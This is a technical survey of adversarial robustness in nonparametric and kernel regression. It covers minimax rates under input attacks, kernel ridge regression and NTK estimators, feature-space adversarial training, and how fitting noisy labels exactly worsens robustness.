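A Lipschitz constant limits how far an attack can move a prediction, but accuracy under attack also depends on how wrong the prediction was before the attack. Adversarial risk includes both the original error and the error the attack adds.

### Two definitions of adversarial risk

Draw a test input X from μ, and let an attacker who knows the fitted function f move it to any point x′ within a distance r. The adversarial risk of f is

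R_r(f) = E max (f(x′) − f₀(X))², with the maximum over all x′ such that ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r,

where E averages over the test input and the training data. At r = 0 it equals the ordinary mean squared error.

This definition compares the prediction at the moved input with the truth at the original one. It suits attacks that tamper with a record, such as altering the pixels of a scanned digit, because the correct answer is still the digit that was written. But even the true function f₀ can have positive risk. If f₀ has slope 1 everywhere, moving the input by r changes its value by r, so the risk is r². If f₀ is constant except for a jump of 1 in the middle of the unit interval, an attack changes its value only for inputs within r of the jump. If inputs are uniformly distributed, a share 2r of them lie there, so the risk is 2r.

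Sometimes the truth moves with the input. An engineer who changes the conductivity in a surrogate's input wants the solution for the new conductivity. The relevant quantity is then

E max (f(x′) − f₀(x′))²,

which compares prediction and truth at the same moved input. We call it the moved-truth risk, and for f₀ it is zero.

The moved-truth risk can be much smaller when f₀ is smooth. Statisticians often measure smoothness by a Hölder condition, which for s ≤ 1 requires |f₀(x) − f₀(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ˢ. For larger s, the derivatives up to the largest integer below s must be bounded, and the highest of them must satisfy the same inequality with exponent s minus that integer. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) uses an estimator whose moved-truth risk is at most of order r^(2s) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and r = 0.1, the attack contributes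 0.0001 to this bound, whereas a true function of slope 1 already has an adversarial risk of 0.01.

From here on, adversarial risk means the usual definition, with the truth at the original input.

### The best attainable rate

With the best possible estimator, the worst-case adversarial risk over functions of smoothness s is of order

r^(2 min(1,s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The data term, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), is the minimax rate without an attack. The attack term, r^(2 min(1,s)), does not depend on n. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) first found such a sum for the largest error over all inputs. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) established the rate above for Hölder classes, and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proved it for Sobolev classes. The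 Sobolev theorem assumes inputs in the unit cube whose density lies between two positive constants, noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and a true function whose Sobolev norm is at most L.

No estimator can avoid the data term, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. To bound the attack term from below, suppose that the estimator f ranges from a to b within a distance r of X. Since f₀(X) is at least (b − a)/2 away from one of these two values, the attacker can cause a squared error of at least (b − a)²/4. An estimator can keep this error small only by being nearly flat, and then it misses the variation of f₀.

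Hou and colleagues prove this lower bound for s > 1 using a smooth bump whose slope does not depend on r. A fitted function that stays close to the bump must rise by order r within a typical ball of radius r. A fitted function that does not stay close has squared error of order r² even without an attack. The risk is therefore at least of order r² in both cases, even if the true function is known to be this bump. For s < 1, they use a row of teeth about 8r wide, with height of order rˢ, which gives a lower bound of order r^(2s).

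The matching upper bound begins with the inequality

(f(x′) − f₀(X))² ≤ 2(f(x′) − f(X))² + 2(f(X) − f₀(X))².

The last part averages to twice the ordinary error. For the other part, take one input coordinate and s ≥ 1. Since f(x′) − f(x) is the integral of the slope f′ between the two points, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

(f(x′) − f(x))² ≤ r ∫ f′(u)² du, with the integral running from x − r to x + r.

If the inputs are evenly distributed, the average over x is at most 2r²∫f′², because each point u lies within r of a set of inputs of length at most 2r. A bounded Sobolev norm limits this integral, so the attack contributes at most a constant times r². Smoothness beyond s = 1 does not improve the exponent of r, because even very smooth functions can have nonzero slopes.

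The average damage from an attack depends on the function's mean squared slope, whereas a Lipschitz constant bounds the slope everywhere. A function that is steep in only a few places can therefore have a low adversarial risk and still fail badly at inputs near those places.

With s = 2, d = 1 and all constants set to one, the data term for 1,000 training points is 1,000^(−0.8) ≈ 0.004, and r² reaches this value at r ≈ 0.063.

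| Attack radius r | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0041 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| 0.063 | 0.0080 | 0.0046 | 0.0041 |
| 0.1 | 0.0140 | 0.0106 | 0.0101 |
| 0.3 | 0.0940 | 0.0906 | 0.0901 |

At r = 0.1, a hundred times more data reduces the risk by only 28 per cent. For s ≥ 1, the two terms are equal when r is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), which is also the typical prediction error without an attack. As more data reduces this error, weaker attacks become the main source of risk. With 100,000 points, the attack term is the larger of the two once r exceeds 0.01.

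The constants can matter as much as the exponents. For example, sin(2πx) has a mean squared slope of 2π² ≈ 19.7, so its adversarial risk at r = 0.05 is about 19.7r² ≈ 0.05.

Predicting less steeply than the truth does not necessarily help. Let f₀(x) = x − 1/2 on the unit interval and let the prediction be c times f₀, with c between 0 and 1. Ignoring the ends of the interval, the attacker can raise the error at x to (1 − c)|x − 1/2| + cr. The average of its square is

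(1 − c)²/12 + c(1 − c)r/2 + c²r².

At r = 0.1, the risk is 0.010 for c = 1 and 0.013 for c = 0.9. Slightly flatter predictions reduce the risk only if r exceeds 1/4, when the attack can move an input by more than a quarter of the input range.

### An estimator that attains the rate

Hou and colleagues start from kernel ridge regression in a Sobolev space of smoothness s on d-dimensional inputs, which is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space if s > d/2. They use the usual regularization parameter for clean data, λ of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for n training points, or about 0.004 when s = 2, d = 1 and n = 1,000.

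They then project the fit onto the Sobolev ball of radius L, replacing it with the function in the ball that is closest in mean square. KRR keeps the Sobolev norm moderate for typical training sets, but an unlucky sample can make it large, so the projection caps it at L. The projection never increases the mean squared distance to the truth, because the ball is convex and contains f₀. The projected function therefore has the small ordinary error and bounded Sobolev norm that the upper bound requires.

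This procedure does not depend on r. For s > d/2, a single fit attains the best rate against attacks of every size, without training on altered inputs.

Restricting f to the ball also controls the moved-truth risk. The error f − f₀ is a difference of two functions in the ball, so its Sobolev norm is at most 2L, and the earlier inequality bounds the largest error. With s = 2, d = 1 and constants set to one, the largest squared error over the interval is of order n^(−0.6), or 0.016 for 1,000 points. No attack can cause a larger squared error, however large r is, and this limit tends to zero as n grows.

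Functions with s ≤ d/2 may be unbounded, and their Sobolev space is not an RKHS. Hou and colleagues therefore run KRR with a smoother kernel of order d and set λ of order n^(−2d/(2s+d)). This λ is no larger than 1/n, and the usual concentration arguments can fail when λ is that small, so they rely on a sharper analysis by Haobo Zhang, Yicheng Li and Qian Lin, which for a Sobolev kernel of order p allows any λ well above n^(−2p/d).

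The projection is followed by frequency truncation, which splits the fitted function into waves, removes those shorter than about 6r and weakens those up to twice that length. For s < 1, this adds at most a constant times L²r^(2s) to the squared error. The remaining waves have frequency at most 1/r, so the function's mean squared slope is at most of order L²r^(2s−2). Multiplying by r² bounds the mean squared change in the function when inputs move by up to r, which is therefore also at most of order L²r^(2s).

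Truncation requires knowing r, and Hou and colleagues prove that for s ≤ d/2, no estimator chosen without knowledge of r can attain the rate for all radii. Their counterexample is a function that tends to infinity at a point x₀, behaving like log(−log‖x − x₀‖) nearby. As n grows, an accurate estimator must take arbitrarily large values near x₀, and an attacker with a fixed radius can then move every nearby input to the peak.

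This obstacle appears only with enormous samples, because the function rises very slowly near x₀. It is only 2.6 at a distance of one millionth from x₀, and 5.4 at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. When s is well below d/2, functions can rise much faster. For example, in three dimensions with s = 1, ‖x − x₀‖^(−0.4) qualifies and reaches 251 at a distance of one millionth.

The smoothness s is rarely known either. To choose λ without it, Hou and colleagues fit KRR with a series of penalties, each half the previous one. They select the strongest penalty whose fit agrees, up to the expected noise, with the fits from all weaker penalties. This method, known as Lepski's principle, multiplies the risk bound by (log n)⁵. At n = 1,000 this factor is about 16,000, so the result concerns the exponent of n and gives no useful error bound for a data set of that size.

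### Very wide networks that stop training early

The same rate holds for very wide networks, whose training is almost the same as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). To define this kernel, let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let ∇f(x) be the vector of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. This vector serves as a feature vector for x, and the NTK is the inner product

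K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩.

Gradient descent with very small steps moves θ at the rate −(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the prediction at any x then changes at the rate

−(1/n) Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

K generally changes as the weights change. But as the layers become wider, each weight needs to change less to fit the data, and K approaches a fixed kernel that can be computed before training. The network then follows gradient descent in that kernel's RKHS, and its training time acts like 1/λ, as the number of steps does in early stopping.

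Hou and colleagues show that, for fully connected ReLU networks, this RKHS is the Sobolev space of order (d + 1)/2. The plain exponential kernel has the same space, and its norm does not bound a function's Lipschitz constant. But adversarial risk is an average, and in one dimension the space has order 1, so the norm bounds the mean squared slope.

They prove that the network attains the minimax rate under attack if training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), which is about 16 for s = 2, d = 1 and 1,000 points. The theorem assumes that the number of input coordinates, d, stays fixed as n grows and that f₀ has smoothness s > d/2, so with ten coordinates f₀ needs more than five derivatives. The network has at least two hidden layers and trains on the squared error, starting from random normal weights arranged so that its initial output is zero.

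The layers must also be extremely wide. The proof uses a bound on the difference between the network and its kernel version that shrinks like m^(−1/12)·√(log m), where m is the smallest width. With constants set to one, this bound falls to 0.1 only at a width of about 10²². Real networks may follow the kernel much more closely than the bound guarantees. The theorem does not cover networks that learn new features during training.

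Hou and colleagues also computed the adversarial risk of the exact kernel version during training, for noisy samples of sin(2πx), a synthetic function of five variables and a medical data set on diabetes. At attack radii r of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the risk fell to a minimum and then rose. The rise also occurs at r = 0, where there is no attack, so these curves support early stopping in general but do not show how much it helps against attacks. The same group has proved that fitting noisy labels exactly prevents the estimator from achieving the rate, which is why stopping matters for it.

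### Adversarial training in feature space

Rates leave open how to reduce the constant in front of r². Adversarial training addresses this directly by fitting the function to the worst version of each training input:

minimise (1/n) Σ max (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + Δ))², with the maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r.

For a nonlinear f, finding the worst Δ is itself a hard optimisation problem, and it has to be solved again whenever f changes. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker move the feature vector φ(x) instead, by any vector v of length at most δ. The prediction changes from ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ to ⟨f, φ(x) + v⟩, so the residual becomes y − f(x) − ⟨f, v⟩. By Cauchy–Schwarz, ⟨f, v⟩ lies between −δ‖f‖ and δ‖f‖, and it reaches both ends when v is a multiple of f. The attacker picks the sign that enlarges the residual, and the worst squared error is exactly

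(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

Any attack that moves an input by a kernel distance of at most δ is also an allowed perturbation of its feature vector. The new objective is therefore an upper bound on the training error under such attacks. The bound can be loose because most vectors φ(x) + v are not the feature vector of any input. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, the feature vector of every input has length 1, but φ(x) + v can have a different length.

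Averaging over the training data and expanding the square gives

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + 2δm‖f‖ + δ²‖f‖²,

where m is the mean absolute residual. Unlike the penalty in KRR, the middle term grows with the size of the residuals, so noisier data automatically receive more regularisation.

The two penalties can behave very differently. Recall the two inputs 0.1 apart with labels −1 and +1, and the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth √2. A function with the values −c and +c has a norm of at least 20c, so for c between 0 and 1 each example contributes at least

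(1 − c + 20δc)².

The best choice is c = 1, which fits both labels exactly, if δ is below 0.05, and c = 0 if δ is above it. KRR instead shrinks the fitted values gradually as λ increases. The 0.05 threshold is half the kernel distance between the inputs. At that δ, an attacker can move both feature vectors to their midpoint and make the examples indistinguishable. For any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a δ of 1 or more produces the zero function.

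The objective is convex, and an algorithm that repeatedly solves a weighted form of KRR can minimise it. It relies on the identity

(a + b)² = min [a²/η + b²/(1 − η)], with the minimum over η between 0 and 1,

which holds for positive a and b, with the minimum at η = a/(a + b). Put a = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| and b = δ‖f‖ for each example. With the η values fixed, the objective is a weighted ridge regression. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

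1. Fit KRR with weight wᵢ on the i-th squared residual and penalty λ. At the start, every weight is 1 and λ = δ.
2. Set wᵢ = 1 + δ‖f‖/|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| and λ = δ² + δm/‖f‖, using the function just fitted.

A small constant prevents division by zero when a residual is zero. Each round takes about as much computation as one ordinary kernel ridge regression fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that a few rounds are usually enough.

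The formula for λ explains a claimed advantage of the new method on clean data. Let R be the RKHS norm of f₀ and σ the size of the noise. The bounds of Ribeiro and colleagues favour a ridge penalty of order σ/(R√n), and setting it requires knowing σ/R. In the new method, δ = 1/√n gives a λ of about this size without knowing σ/R, because m is close to σ and ‖f‖ is close to R.

The resulting bound on the squared error at the training inputs is 32σR/√n + 16R²/n, compared with 2(σ + R)²/√n for KRR with λ = 1/√n. For large n, the new bound is smaller only if σ is below about 7 per cent of R or above about 14 times R. Both bounds may be far from the actual error.

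In simulations with a kernel of intermediate smoothness (Matérn-5/2), the method with δ proportional to 1/√n matched cross-validated KRR on a smooth function, where the test error of both fell like n^(−1.08). On a non-smooth function, the method's error fell more slowly than KRR's, like n^(−0.37) compared with n^(−0.63), so the default δ does not adapt fully to roughness.

### How far may the input move?

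To use the method against real attacks, we need to convert δ into a distance between inputs. Since D² = 2 − 2k(x, x′) for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the condition D ≤ δ means that k(x, x′) ≥ 1 − δ²/2. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−h²/ℓ²), solving for h gives

h ≤ ℓ·√(log(2/(2 − δ²))),

which is about δℓ/√2 for small δ. For the exponential kernel exp(−h/ℓ) the limit is ℓ·log(2/(2 − δ²)), or about ℓδ²/2.

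Ribeiro and colleagues list these limits with δ where δ² should be. Their appendix sets D equal to 2 − 2k(x, x′) when it should set D² equal to it, so the protected distances they list are too large.

| Kernel, ℓ = 1 | δ | Protected distance | Distance from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.226 |
| Gaussian | 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.071 |
| Exponential | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.051 |
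| Exponential | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0050 |

For a Gaussian kernel with δ = 0.01, the printed formula gives a protected distance ten times too large. This error does not affect the closed form or the experiments, which use direct attacks on the inputs.

Protecting against a shift of 0.1 in the test input requires δ = 0.14 with the Gaussian kernel and δ = 0.44 with the exponential kernel. The latter is almost halfway to the value at which the method always returns the zero function.

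### Test errors with and without an attack

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on five data sets. In one of them, Abalone, the task is to predict a shellfish's age from eight physical measurements. They report R² scores, which the table converts to 1 − R², the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels. Always predicting the average age would give an error of 1.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean distance up to 0.1 | Each measurement by up to 0.1 |
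|---|---|---|---|
| KRR, cross-validated | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| Feature space, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Feature space, δ = 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Feature space, δ = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Input space, Euclidean attacks | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| Input space, attacks on each measurement | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1.11 |

KRR and the feature-space method with its default δ are equally accurate on clean inputs, but their errors under attack differ by 0.29 in the last column. The minimax theorem determines only the powers of r and n, so it does not capture such a difference. Raising δ to 0.1 gives the lowest error under the strongest attack but increases the clean error by almost half.

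On the other four data sets, the default version also had a lower error than KRR under the strongest attack, by 0.05 to 0.23, and its error on unattacked inputs was no higher. The evidence is weakest for an air pollution data set with only 60 cities, where the ranges of the two methods' scores overlap considerably.

The bandwidth and λ for KRR came from cross-validation on clean data. A larger λ or a wider bandwidth might have made KRR more robust, so the comparison does not show how well KRR could do if tuned against attacks. The errors under attack are probably somewhat too low for every method, since a search for the worst input can miss it.

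Training on attacked inputs hardly improved on KRR, which is surprising because an exact solution of this input-space problem would have the lowest possible training error under attack at the radius used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise, which would mean that 300 passes of an approximate method did not solve the input-space problem well. Their paper also reports this baseline's training radius inconsistently, as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table of results.

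## Why does fitting the training data exactly make attacks worse?

The estimators that attain the best rate under attack avoid fitting all of the label noise, either by using a penalty or by stopping training early. Large neural networks are often trained until they fit every label exactly, including the noise, and many still predict well on new inputs. Overfitting is called benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its average error still tends to zero as the data grow.

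An accurate estimator can be made to fit the training data exactly by changing its value at each of the n training inputs to the observed label. Its mean squared error stays the same, because a fresh test input lands on one of these points with probability zero. But an attacker can move a test input onto one of them, where the estimator returns the noisy label.

### The spiky kernel

Standard kernels don't overfit benignly when the number of input coordinates is fixed. In one dimension, the minimum-norm interpolant of the exponential kernel joins neighbouring labels with nearly straight lines once the training points are dense. A prediction between two neighbours is then a weighted average of their labels. Its mean squared error is about two thirds of the noise variance σ², and adding more points doesn't reduce it.

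Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove a general lower bound on error for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of order between d/2 and 3d/4. If a function's training error is below the noise variance σ² by a fixed fraction, and its RKHS norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant, its mean squared error stays above a fixed multiple of σ². Such a function follows the noise at a constant fraction of the n training points, and it is too smooth to return quickly to the true function. The error around each of these points covers a region with a volume of order 1/n, so the total affected volume does not shrink as n grows.

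The remedy is a kernel that lets the function return faster. Haas and colleagues add a narrow spike to a smooth kernel k:

k_spiky(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + ρ·exp(−‖x − x′‖/w).

If the width w is far smaller than the distance between any two training inputs, the spike adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix K and almost nothing elsewhere. The coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolant are therefore close to

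α = (K + ρI)⁻¹y,

which is the KRR formula with nλ = ρ. Away from the training points the spikes vanish, and the interpolant agrees with KRR for the smooth kernel. At xᵢ, the spike adds ραᵢ, which by the formula for α is the KRR residual at that point. The interpolant is a ridge regression with a thin needle at each training point, just tall enough to reach the label.

With a suitable ρ, this interpolant attains the optimal rate for average error up to a factor of (log n)². The needles must be extremely thin, because the closest two of n random points on an interval are typically about 1/n² apart. For 1,000 points on the unit interval, the theorem requires a width below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The needles then cover less than a thousandth of the interval, but where the interpolant has to fit a label error of 1, its slope exceeds ten million.

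Neural networks can also produce needles. Haas and colleagues added the small, fast wave 0.014·sin(100t + π/4) to the ReLU activation of a two-layer network with 20,000 neurons. The network fitted 15 noisy points on a circle exactly and came close to the best possible test error, while the same network with plain ReLU predicted poorly.

### The worst training label within reach

Peng and Yang show that every exact fit is vulnerable, whatever method produced it. Suppose the true function is zero, so that each label is pure noise, yᵢ = εᵢ. An exact fit must take the value εᵢ at xᵢ. The attacker looks at the training points within a distance r of the test input X and moves X onto the one with the largest error. The adversarial risk is therefore at least

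E max εᵢ², with the maximum over all i such that ‖xᵢ − X‖ ≤ r.

For normally distributed noise, the smallest worst-case risk that an exact fit can guarantee is, up to constants, this term plus the best rate attainable without requiring an exact fit. Peng and Yang prove the matching upper bound by changing an accurate estimator only at the training points or in tiny neighbourhoods of them. Smooth exact fits can also attain the bound, so the extra risk does not come from jumps in the fitted function.

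If inputs are spread evenly over the unit interval and r = 0.01, the attacker can reach an interval of length 0.02, which contains about two of 100 training points. The expected maximum of two squared normal errors is (1 + 2/π)σ², or about 1.6σ². With 10,000 training points, about 200 are within reach, and the expected maximum rises to about 9σ². The last column of the table gives the best attainable risk without exact fitting, for s = 2 and all constants set to one.

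| Training points | Points within reach | Added risk, in units of σ² | Best risk without exact fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.0041 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 9.0 | 0.0007 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 13.2 | 0.0002 |

More data makes an exact fit less robust, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. The added risk grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of the number of training points within reach of the attack. If the true function f₀ is bounded, predicting zero everywhere has bounded risk, so with enough data it has lower risk than every exact fit.

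When a model fits the training data exactly, even tiny attacks can add more risk than the ordinary error. If the attack radius r is so small that most test inputs have no training point within reach, the added risk is of order nrᵈ, the share of inputs that do have one. For 10,000 training points on the interval and s = 2, the added risk exceeds the ordinary error once r passes about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Without exact fitting, this happens only at r ≈ 0.025.

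Additional input coordinates help protect against attacks because they spread the training points out. With 10,000 points in a unit cube, a ball of radius r = 0.1 contains about 314 of them in two dimensions, 0.5 in five and 0.000003 in ten. This protection depends on the inputs filling the space. It also weakens if the attacker has a separate budget for each coordinate, since the Euclidean attack radius then grows with the dimension.

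### How loose must the fit be?

If the fitted function may miss each label by up to a tolerance δ, it has to fit only the part of each error εᵢ that exceeds δ. The added risk is then the expected maximum of (|εᵢ| − δ)² over the points within reach with |εᵢ| > δ. With 200 points within reach, the added risk falls from 9.0σ² at δ = 0 to 4.0σ² at δ = σ, 1.1σ² at 2σ, 0.07σ² at 3σ and 0.001σ² at 4σ.

Peng and Yang prove that a tolerance of order √(log n) restores the best attainable rate. A tolerance that grows more slowly, like (log n)^t with t below 1/2, does not restore it, because the risk falls more slowly than any power of n once a typical ball contains at least one training point.

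Requiring the function to fit the data within a tolerance δ becomes harmless when δ is about as large as the largest error in the data, because the function then no longer has to follow the noise. Among 10,000 normal errors with standard deviation σ, the largest is typically about 4σ, so with δ = 4σ the true function would often count as a fit.

The corollary for neural networks applies only if the mean squared training error is at most a constant times σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, this threshold is on the order of one ten-thousandth of the noise variance. Many networks finish training with an error well above it, so the theorem gives no direct bound for them.

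### Simulations and fuel consumption

Peng and Yang compared six estimators on three smooth functions, with inputs between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. For the function x³ − x and 80 training points, the median losses over 100 repetitions were:

| Estimator | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no exact fitting | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
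| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network, exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular kernel gives a training point unlimited weight as the test input approaches it, so the kernel overfits benignly, much like the spiky kernel. Its loss is close to the ordinary local polynomial's without an attack, but five times as large under attack. The network's loss under attack is very uncertain, with a standard error of 2.2.

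For the function x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, raising the number of training points from 80 to 300 reduced the ordinary local polynomial's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but increased the singular kernel's loss from 1.23 to 2.25. An attack can reach about 4 training points out of 80, and their largest squared label error is expected to be 1.23. With 300 training points, it can reach about 15, and the expected value is 2.22. The theory doesn't guarantee so close a match to the measured losses, which include other errors, but the match suggests that the worst label within reach causes most of the singular kernel's loss.

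In their real-data example, they trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower, both scaled from 0 to 1. Between passes 30 and 1,000 through the data, its median error on unaltered test inputs rose by 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an attacker could change each input by up to 0.1, the error rose from 1.31 to 3.04, though the 3.04 has a standard error of 1.2. The error under attack was lowest after 20 passes and the ordinary error after 30, so using clean data to choose when to stop would have meant training slightly too long to minimize the error under attack. With all seven predictors, long training raised the error under attack by a smaller proportion, as the argument about dimension would suggest.

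### Minimum-norm interpolants and long training

Peng and Yang's lower bound applies to the worst-case true function. Hou and colleagues prove a similar bound for the minimum-norm interpolant of the neural tangent kernel, and theirs holds for every bounded true function. If the noise is normal and the number of training points within the attack radius r grows with n, the interpolant's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nrᵈ).

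Training never quite reaches the interpolant, so the damage depends on how long training runs. By time t, gradient descent with very small steps has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−ρt/n) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue ρ. The smallest eigenvalue is proportional, up to constant factors, to the smallest distance between two training inputs, which is typically of order n^(−2/d). The last component of the noise therefore enters the fit only when t is well above n^(1+2/d).

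Their theorem guarantees the logarithmic lower bound for every training time beyond n^(1+6/d). In one dimension with 100 points, this threshold is 10¹⁴, whereas the best stopping time for s = 2 is about 6, with constants set to one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the training times between these two values. The bound also holds beyond the same threshold for a spiky version of the neural tangent kernel, even though the resulting estimator's average error without an attack tends to zero.

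Experiments fill part of the gap. In the risk curves described earlier, the risk rose steeply late in training in one dimension, but levelled off at a high value for the five-variable function and the diabetes data. Hou and colleagues also trained a real network with 100,000 neurons on ten points, and its risk likewise fell and then rose. The fitted curve was smooth at the best stopping time but had sharp peaks at the noisy points by the end of training.

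They then tried to repair overfitted models by smoothing. The method draws random inputs around each test input with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, discards the most extreme predictions and averages the rest. In one dimension this kept the risk stable up to a million training steps, but it performed poorly on the five-variable function and the diabetes data. A likely reason is that the peaks are wider in higher dimensions. With 400 points on an interval, neighbours are about 0.0025 apart, so the random inputs spread over many peaks and the errors cancel. In five dimensions the typical spacing is about 0.3 and the random inputs lie about 0.2 from the test input, so most of them stay near the same few training points.

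### The same effect in linear regression

In linear regression, where f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, an attacker who can move the input by a distance of up to r can change the prediction by up to r‖θ‖. Hao and Zhang (2024) use this in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* to show that the adversarial risk is at least the ordinary risk plus r²E‖θ‖², and at most twice that sum. They prove that under the standard conditions for benign overfitting, and with noise that is not too small, the ordinary risk of the minimum-norm interpolant tends to zero while E‖θ‖² grows without limit.

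Suppose each input has a few informative coordinates and N weak ones, which are independent and have variance v. When N is much larger than the number of training inputs n, the weak parts of different training inputs are nearly perpendicular and have squared length of about Nv. They add about Nv to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products and little elsewhere, as the spike in the spiky kernel does. The model uses the weak coordinates to fit the label noise, which has variance σ², and the weights this requires have a squared norm of about nσ²/(Nv). On a new input, these weights contribute a mean squared error of v times their squared norm, or about nσ²/N.

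With n = 1,000, N = 1,000,000 and Nv = σ² = 1, the error from the stored noise is only 0.001, because a new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs. But the squared norm is 1,000, so an attack with r = 0.1 adds 10 to the risk.

Ridge regression lowers the norm, but Hao and Zhang show that for some problems no λ gives both low adversarial risk and a fast decline in ordinary risk. In these problems the true weights extend far into the weak coordinates, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also removes signal. This is consistent with the theorem that regularised kernel regression attains the best rate under attack, because that theorem keeps the dimension fixed and bounds the Sobolev norm of f₀.

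Fitting the training data exactly can do less harm in classification than in regression, because a classifier only needs to get the sign right. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have near-optimal risk, with and without an attack, if the perturbations are moderate.

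### The law of robustness

A well-known theorem seems to point the other way, since it links robustness to larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with p adjustable parameters of moderate size, n examples and d input coordinates. If such a model fits noisy labels with a training error clearly below the noise level, then up to constants and logarithmic factors its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

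L ≥ √(nd/p).

Fitting the data takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about nd.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry: a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Uniform inputs on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Suppose each label is −1 or +1 at random. A fixed function with a small L cannot be near both values often, so it is near at least one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half the labels have that value, so the function fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of about eᵖ functions, and one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, which is that L must be at least about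 √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke compare this with published experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so nd is about one to ten million. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about three million. They call the comparison highly speculative.

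*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions of the law with explicit constants, including one for models that return vectors, as operator surrogates do. If Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of the j-th of K output coordinates, then √(ΣLⱼ²) obeys the same bound whatever K is. The bound for the ordinary Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the input. The constants are not optimised. For a data set the size of MNIST and c = 1, the single-output bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters, so the law is more useful for describing scaling than for certifying a particular model.

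Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the conjecture that large models which overfit benignly are also more robust. Their result does not contradict the law, which makes size a necessary condition for smoothness but not a sufficient one. Their linear models are also not large by the law's standard. A linear function of d coordinates has d parameters, so the law requires a Lipschitz constant of order √n. In the example with 1,000 training points this is 32, the same as the norm of the fitted weights. Peter also cites work on random-feature models that are not robust no matter how many parameters they have.

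In low dimensions, extra parameters cannot help. According to Peter, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d) for any inputs in a bounded region, whatever the value of p. This is because neighbouring training points are only about n^(−1/d) apart, but their labels differ by the noise. The needles and the curse of sample size both occur in this setting.

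In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are far apart, so a smooth function can fit their labels exactly. Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a bump of width 1 and height yᵢ over each training point, which takes n(d + 1) parameters. The construction shows that their law is nearly tight, but it is useless for prediction because it returns zero away from the training points.

### When the labels carry little noise

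The added risk from exact fitting is proportional to σ². For 10,000 points on the interval and r = 0.01, the added risk is 0.0009 at σ = 0.01, about the same as the best attainable risk of 0.0007. At σ = 0.001 it is 0.000009, which is negligible. Bubeck and Sellke's law also requires noise, because without noise the model class could contain a smooth function that fits every label.

Without noise, f₀ passes through all the training points. If f₀ is also in the RKHS, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant is at most ‖f₀‖. With a nonexpansive kernel, ‖f₀‖ is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the interpolant, however many points it fits. Hao and Zhang make the same observation for linear models and conclude that fitting the noise causes the vulnerability.

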